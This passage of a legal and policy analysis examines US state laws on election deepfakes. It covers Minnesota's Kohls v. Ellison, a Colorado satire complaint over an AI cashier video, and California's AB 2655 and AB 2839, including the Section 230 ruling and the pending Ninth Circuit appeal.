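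Minnesota's approach gives creators an easy way to protect themselves, because they can choose their own label. It gives less protection to people who share a copy after the label has disappeared. States United's *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the group that represented Minnesota's attorney general free of charge on appeal, says that the law does not apply to clearly unbelievable content such as Kohls's parody. The page omits the finding that the law might apply to the same video without the label. If Kohls has won on whether the law covers his parody, the victory is informal, because no court has barred Minnesota from prosecuting him.

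Liberty Justice Center (2026), a group that litigates free speech cases, supported a request for the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the appeal, but the court refused. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit that X Corp. filed in 2025. Kohls can still offer new evidence of standing, and neither court has decided whether the law is constitutional.

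### The Colorado cashier video

Colorado's 2024 deepfake law exempts satire, and a 2026 dispute shows how much that exemption helped the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank. The institute opposed Proposition NN, a measure to let the state keep more tax revenue. It posted a 45-second AI-generated video that depicted Senator Cathy Kipp, who had sponsored the measure, as a grocery cashier. In the video, she refuses to give a customer change because management has decided to keep it for education.

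Wilson (2026) reported in *State Senator Tests Colorado’s ‘Deepfake Disclosure’ Law* that a small notice reading "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" appeared for about three seconds. Kipp filed a complaint on 5 August, and the secretary of state's office investigated. In September the state's Elections Division took up the case and said the institute had failed to include the clear disclaimer the law required.

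Hearing officer Macon Cowles dismissed the complaint, as Focal News reported on 25 November in *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). Cowles agreed that the disclaimer was too small and too brief but found that the video was exempt as parody or satire, terms the law does not define. The Elections Division had argued that the video was political advocacy and did not parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done.

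The exemption spared the institute a penalty, but it still had to go through the proceeding and needed a lawyer. The complaint was pending for at least part of the campaign over Proposition NN, which voters approved on 3 November. State officials and the state's hearing officer disagreed about whether the video was satire, so a cautious speaker could not have relied on the exemption in advance.

This supports Kohls's point that a legal defense can come too late to reassure people. It is weaker evidence that people stay silent, because there is no mention in either report of the institute withdrawing the video or softening its campaign. Someone without a lawyer might well have done so. AB 2839 would have put such a person at greater risk than Colorado's law did, because any viewer could have taken them straight to court. Colorado still had two other deepfake complaints to review when Focal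 News reported the dismissal.

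## The argument against platform removal duties and Newsom's role

In Colorado, a hearing officer decided whether the cashier video was satire. Under AB 2655, a reviewer at YouTube or X would have made that decision within days, without having to hear from the video's creator first. Kohls argues that this is state censorship carried out by private companies, even though AB 2655 exempted satire without requiring a label.

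The fullest version of the argument is in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which Kohls filed jointly with Rumble, The Babylon Bee and Rickert in March 2026. The lawyers argue that a platform can be sued for wrongly leaving a video up but faces no penalty for wrongly taking one down. AB 2655 also leaves "satire" and "parody" undefined, so a cautious platform would remove anything doubtful.

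### The Harris video under AB 2655

California never enforced AB 2655, so its effect on the Harris video is hypothetical. If the law had applied in July 2024 and a Californian had reported the video to YouTube at 6 p.m. on Friday 26 July, the day Kohls posted it, YouTube would have had to answer by 6 a.m. on Sunday. If the video qualified for removal, YouTube would have had to take it down by 6 p.m. on Monday.

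A reviewer would first have asked whether a reasonable person would take the video for an authentic record. The title included the word "PARODY", but the voice and the campaign branding were realistic. The reviewer would then have asked whether the video was reasonably likely to harm Harris's reputation or electoral prospects. Kohls could hardly have denied that, because his lawyer Theodore Frank wrote in the lawsuit that Kohls hoped the video had reduced her chance of winning, according to a newspaper report excerpted in HLLI's *SF Chronicle*. His main protection would then have been the satire exemption.

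If Harris had reported the video and the reviewer had judged it to be satire and left it up, she could have sued for a court order. The law's wording gives the same right to any "elected official" who reports a post, which would include Newsom. If the reviewer had taken the video down, nobody could have sued YouTube under AB 2655. Kohls would have had to persuade YouTube to restore it, and the law gave him no procedure for doing so. An industry group compared the bill to the takedown system for copyright, but copyright law lets uploaders file a formal counter-notice.

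The duty to remove copies could have made things worse. Musk's post lacked the parody title, so X would have had more reason to remove it than Kohls's. After removing it, X would have had to find and remove other deceptive posts that were "substantially similar". Software that compares videos would probably have flagged Kohls's original, and for the original to stay up, someone at X would have had to notice the title and decide that it made a difference.

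### Would platforms have removed too much?

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raised this concern while the bill was still in the Assembly, before Kohls made his video. According to a committee analysis quoted by Alliance Defending Freedom, the ACLU warned that platforms vetting millions of posts would "aggressively censor or prohibit speech out of caution". The platforms had no sure way to tell which posts were deceptive.

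The bill was stricter at that point than the enacted law. In April the California Assembly Committee on Elections (2024) described a version that required platforms to detect deceptive content and prevent users from posting it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 2 July, described a version that still covered platforms that did not know that content was deceptive but should have. The enacted law relied mainly on reports from users and required removal only if the platform acted knowingly or recklessly.

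This knowledge standard is the best reply to Kohls. A platform that honestly mistakes a malicious deepfake for satire has probably not been reckless, and so has not broken the law. But it might have to go to court to show that, which would usually cost more than removing the video. AB 2655 also gave these suits precedence over other cases.

The threat was also smaller than the joint brief suggests. The brief predicts "endless lawsuits", but a plaintiff could win only a court order, not damages. A company as large as YouTube could have left a doubtful parody up until a judge ordered its removal. Rumble would have found that harder. Its users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review content by hand. For each report, they might have needed to find out who was running in a local race and what the candidate had really said. Rumble's side counted at least 866 candidates for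 2026 alone.

The lawyers are less convincing about the deadlines. They argue that the 36-hour limit makes the 72-hour limit irrelevant, because a platform must decide what to do before it answers the report. But the law requires only a description of any action "taken or not taken". A platform could reply that it was still reviewing the video, although a candidate unhappy with that answer might sue.

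They also write that AB 2655 was the reason Rickert did not repost the Harris video. In their 2025 brief, the plaintiffs had attributed this to AB 2839, which makes more sense, since AB 2655 put no duties on users. She may have had both laws in mind.

The Harris video was still on YouTube in March 2026, with a notice reading "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. YouTube was evidently willing to host the parody when no official could sue over it, but that doesn't settle what it would have done under AB 2655. During the law's removal period, labeling qualifying content would not have been an acceptable substitute for removing it. Kohls has by far his largest following on YouTube, with about 386,000 subscribers against some 10,000 on Rumble, and YouTube did not challenge the law as Rumble and X did.

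NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, supports the challengers in the appeal. It argues that notice-and-takedown rules lead to over-censorship and that platforms will struggle to separate malicious deepfakes from satire. NetChoice has an obvious interest, since companies like its members would bear the costs. But the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group without that interest, made similar objections. Terr, FIRE's director of public advocacy, complained in *FIRE statement on California’s Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act* that platforms would have to block content that "isn't actually defamatory" and answer every public complaint within 36 hours.

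A Babylon Bee article shows how hard the sorting can be. The fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources about "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" before concluding that the story had no basis in fact, and later reclassified it as satire. AB 2655 would not have covered a written article, but if professional fact-checkers can miss a joke, a hurried content reviewer could too.

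### The case for removal

Marc Berman, the Assembly member who wrote AB 2655, was worried about other kinds of deepfakes. Berman (2024) cited a fake video of Ukraine's president ordering his forces to surrender, invented audio of a Taiwanese presidential candidate endorsing his opponents, and a sexually explicit deepfake of Cara Hunter, a candidate in Northern Ireland. None of these is satire. Labels would do little for someone in Hunter's position, and neither would more speech, the alternative that Kohls's side recommends.

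Supporters thought AB 2655's limits would protect comedians. Assemblymember Berman's office stressed in *Bill to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes Passes Legislature* (2024) that platforms would act after a complaint and that the law applied close to an election. In *CA AB 2655 Support Letter* (Smith, 2024), the president of Verified Voting, an election security group, wrote that the bill covered only "demonstrably untrue and provably false content". Common Cause, which campaigns on voting and government ethics, said AB 2839 did not cover anything obviously fake, jokey or satirical. AB 2655 used nearly the same definition of deceptive content.

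Smith's point is partly right, since a platform can often establish that a candidate never said the words in a video. But it can often establish the same thing about satire. The platform has to use judgment to decide whether the video is a joke and whether it is likely to lose the candidate votes.

Kohls's side also overstates its case by claiming in the joint brief that California did not prove that the content it targets had "ever deceived a single voter". Yet in striking down AB 2839, Mendez had found that ordinary people mistook the plaintiffs' own videos for authentic ones. California's expert conceded that the evidence on the effects of deepfakes is thin, but Mendez's finding makes it hard to treat deception as purely speculative.

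### What Newsom did

Newsom's reaction to the Harris video is Kohls's best example of how an exemption can fail. Kohls had labeled the video a parody, and the governor still said that it "should be illegal". According to Kohls, platforms learned from this how the state would read the satire exemption. In the hypothetical case above, Newsom would have posted on the Sunday, and YouTube would have had one day left to decide on removal. Kohls responded to Newsom with a second Harris parody, which his complaint describes as punching back at a bully.

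The courts, not Newsom, would decide what the exemption meant. When he announced in September that he had made the parody illegal, he was also talking about AB 2839, which had a narrower exemption. Still, a platform's lawyers would have known what the governor thought of the video and that any official who agreed with him could report it and sue.

His opponents make a further charge, that lawmakers acted on his demand. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Rumble v. Bonta* (2025), the lawyers for Kohls's co-plaintiffs say that the legislature responded to Newsom's post by "fast-tracking" the two bills. The record gives this only partial support:

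- 14 February 2024: Berman introduces AB 2655. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)*, it merely extends an existing ban on distributing deceptive media without a disclosure. Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduces AB 2839 the same month.
- 21 March: Berman's amendments, published by the California Legislature, turn AB 2655 into the Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act. They also delete a clause that preserved platforms' rights under Section 230.
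- 10 April: An Assembly committee considers both bills. AB 2655 already places duties on platforms. The California Assembly Committee on Elections describes a version of AB 2839 that presumes people who distribute intentionally falsified files know they are false, unless they can rebut this.
- 28 July: Newsom responds to the Harris video and promises to sign a bill.
- 23 August: Lawmakers amend AB 2839 so that satire that could pass for real is exempt only if it carries a label.
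- 28 August: The legislature passes AB 2655.

Newsom's post therefore did not prompt either bill, and platforms would have faced duties without it. The late August vote is weak evidence of fast-tracking, because the legislative session ended on 31 August and California lawmakers pass many bills in the last days of a session.

The amendment of 23 August is much better evidence for Kohls. It came 26 days after Newsom's post promising to outlaw videos like Kohls's, and it narrowed the protection for satire by removing an unconditional exemption that would have covered them. Pellerin said she had worked out the change with the governor's office. This does not prove that the Harris video prompted the amendment. The amendment also has little bearing on platform removal, because lawmakers left AB 2655's exemption unconditional.

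Newsom gave broader reasons. "Safeguarding the integrity of elections is essential to democracy," he said in a statement quoted in Blaze Media's *Gavin Newsom chuckles as he signs bills restricting AI use*, adding that the measures would help foster "transparent and trustworthy AI". He signed the two bills on stage at a technology conference in San Francisco, along with a third, AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose their use of AI in ads. "So that's how easy it is to govern," he joked. Musk reposted the Harris video the next morning.

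A year later, on 1 October 2025, Newsom posted AI satire of his own, a manipulated video of Vice President JD Vance talking about the government shutdown in a squeaky voice and cartoonish clothes. Soave (2025), in *Gavin Newsom Loves AI Satire Now!*, found this ironic but reported no explanation from Newsom. Sharing the video was less inconsistent with the laws Newsom signed than it looks, since few people would take it for a real recording. It was more inconsistent with his 2024 post, in which he objected to manipulating a voice in an ad like Kohls's without limiting his objection to convincing fakes.

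### The Section 230 ruling

AB 2655 failed because it conflicted with Section 230, which bars states from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. That conflict had little to do with Kohls, Newsom or satire. Lawmakers knew of this problem, since the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis predicted a challenge on that ground. On 6 September 2024, LaRoe and Loy (2024), writing for the First Amendment Coalition, asked Newsom to veto the bill because of the conflict.

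Mendez agreed with the critics on 5 August 2025. Deciding whether to take content down is a basic part of publishing, so a law that penalizes a platform for leaving content up treats the platform as a publisher. He considered labeling similar to editing, and held that the reporting system depended on the removal and labeling duties. He also found that the reporting duty conflicted with another part of Section 230, which protects services that give users the technical means to restrict objectionable material. "No parts of AB 2655 can be salvaged," he said, as quoted in Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

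The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) confirms that ruling. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute writes on its case page that the court "did not address" AB 2655, but this is accurate only for Mendez's later decision on AB 2839. On the same page, the Institute describes Kohls's side as defending the Section 230 ruling on appeal.

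Mendez entered that judgment for X Corp. and Rumble, not for Kohls. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California recorded that California agreed to spare other platforms too, and that Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert agreed in return that Mendez need not rule on their constitutional claims. No court has therefore decided whether AB 2655 was censorship under the First Amendment.

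Mendez accepted the over-removal argument when he explained why the law would cause harm, saying that platforms would "censor too much to avoid liability" and that this would hurt users and the public. But his legal reasoning would apply equally to a law that covered only fakes like the one of Ukraine's president. Section 230 also protects platforms when they remove content by choice, so the ruling would not help Kohls if YouTube took down his videos.

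### California's appeal

California appealed on 19 September 2025 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal covers only AB 2655, the platform law. The joint brief notes that California did not appeal the decision against AB 2839, so that ruling stands regardless of the appeal's outcome.

In its January 2026 opening brief, the state argued that AB 2655 imposes the same duty on all large platforms, whether or not they act as publishers, according to MLex's *California asks US appeals court to allow election communications law* (2026). It also argued that platforms need not search for deceptive posts, and that they have no editorial discretion over content they must remove. The last argument seems weak because the state itself took away the platforms' choice about what to publish, which is the challengers' complaint, and because the Ninth Circuit held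 in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) that removing content is something publishers do.

The state's more serious worry is that Mendez's reading would stop it from acting against other dangerous material online. The challengers reply that the Ninth Circuit has let some claims over child sexual abuse material and fraudulent ads proceed. Courts have allowed claims where a platform's duty came from something other than publishing, such as a contract or the design of a product. AB 2655 seems to create no such duty.

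X Corp. filed its own brief in March. Its law firm, Cahill (2026), counted eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers. As of August 2026, Kohls's lawyers listed no hearing or decision after their March filing, and the appeal appears to have still been pending in early December.

If the Ninth Circuit vacates the judgment, California's promise not to enforce AB 2655 ends and the constitutional claims become active again. The challengers have also asked the appeals court to rule for them on those claims. California has already conceded that AB 2655 regulates speech based on its content and must pass strict scrutiny, the test that AB 2839 failed.
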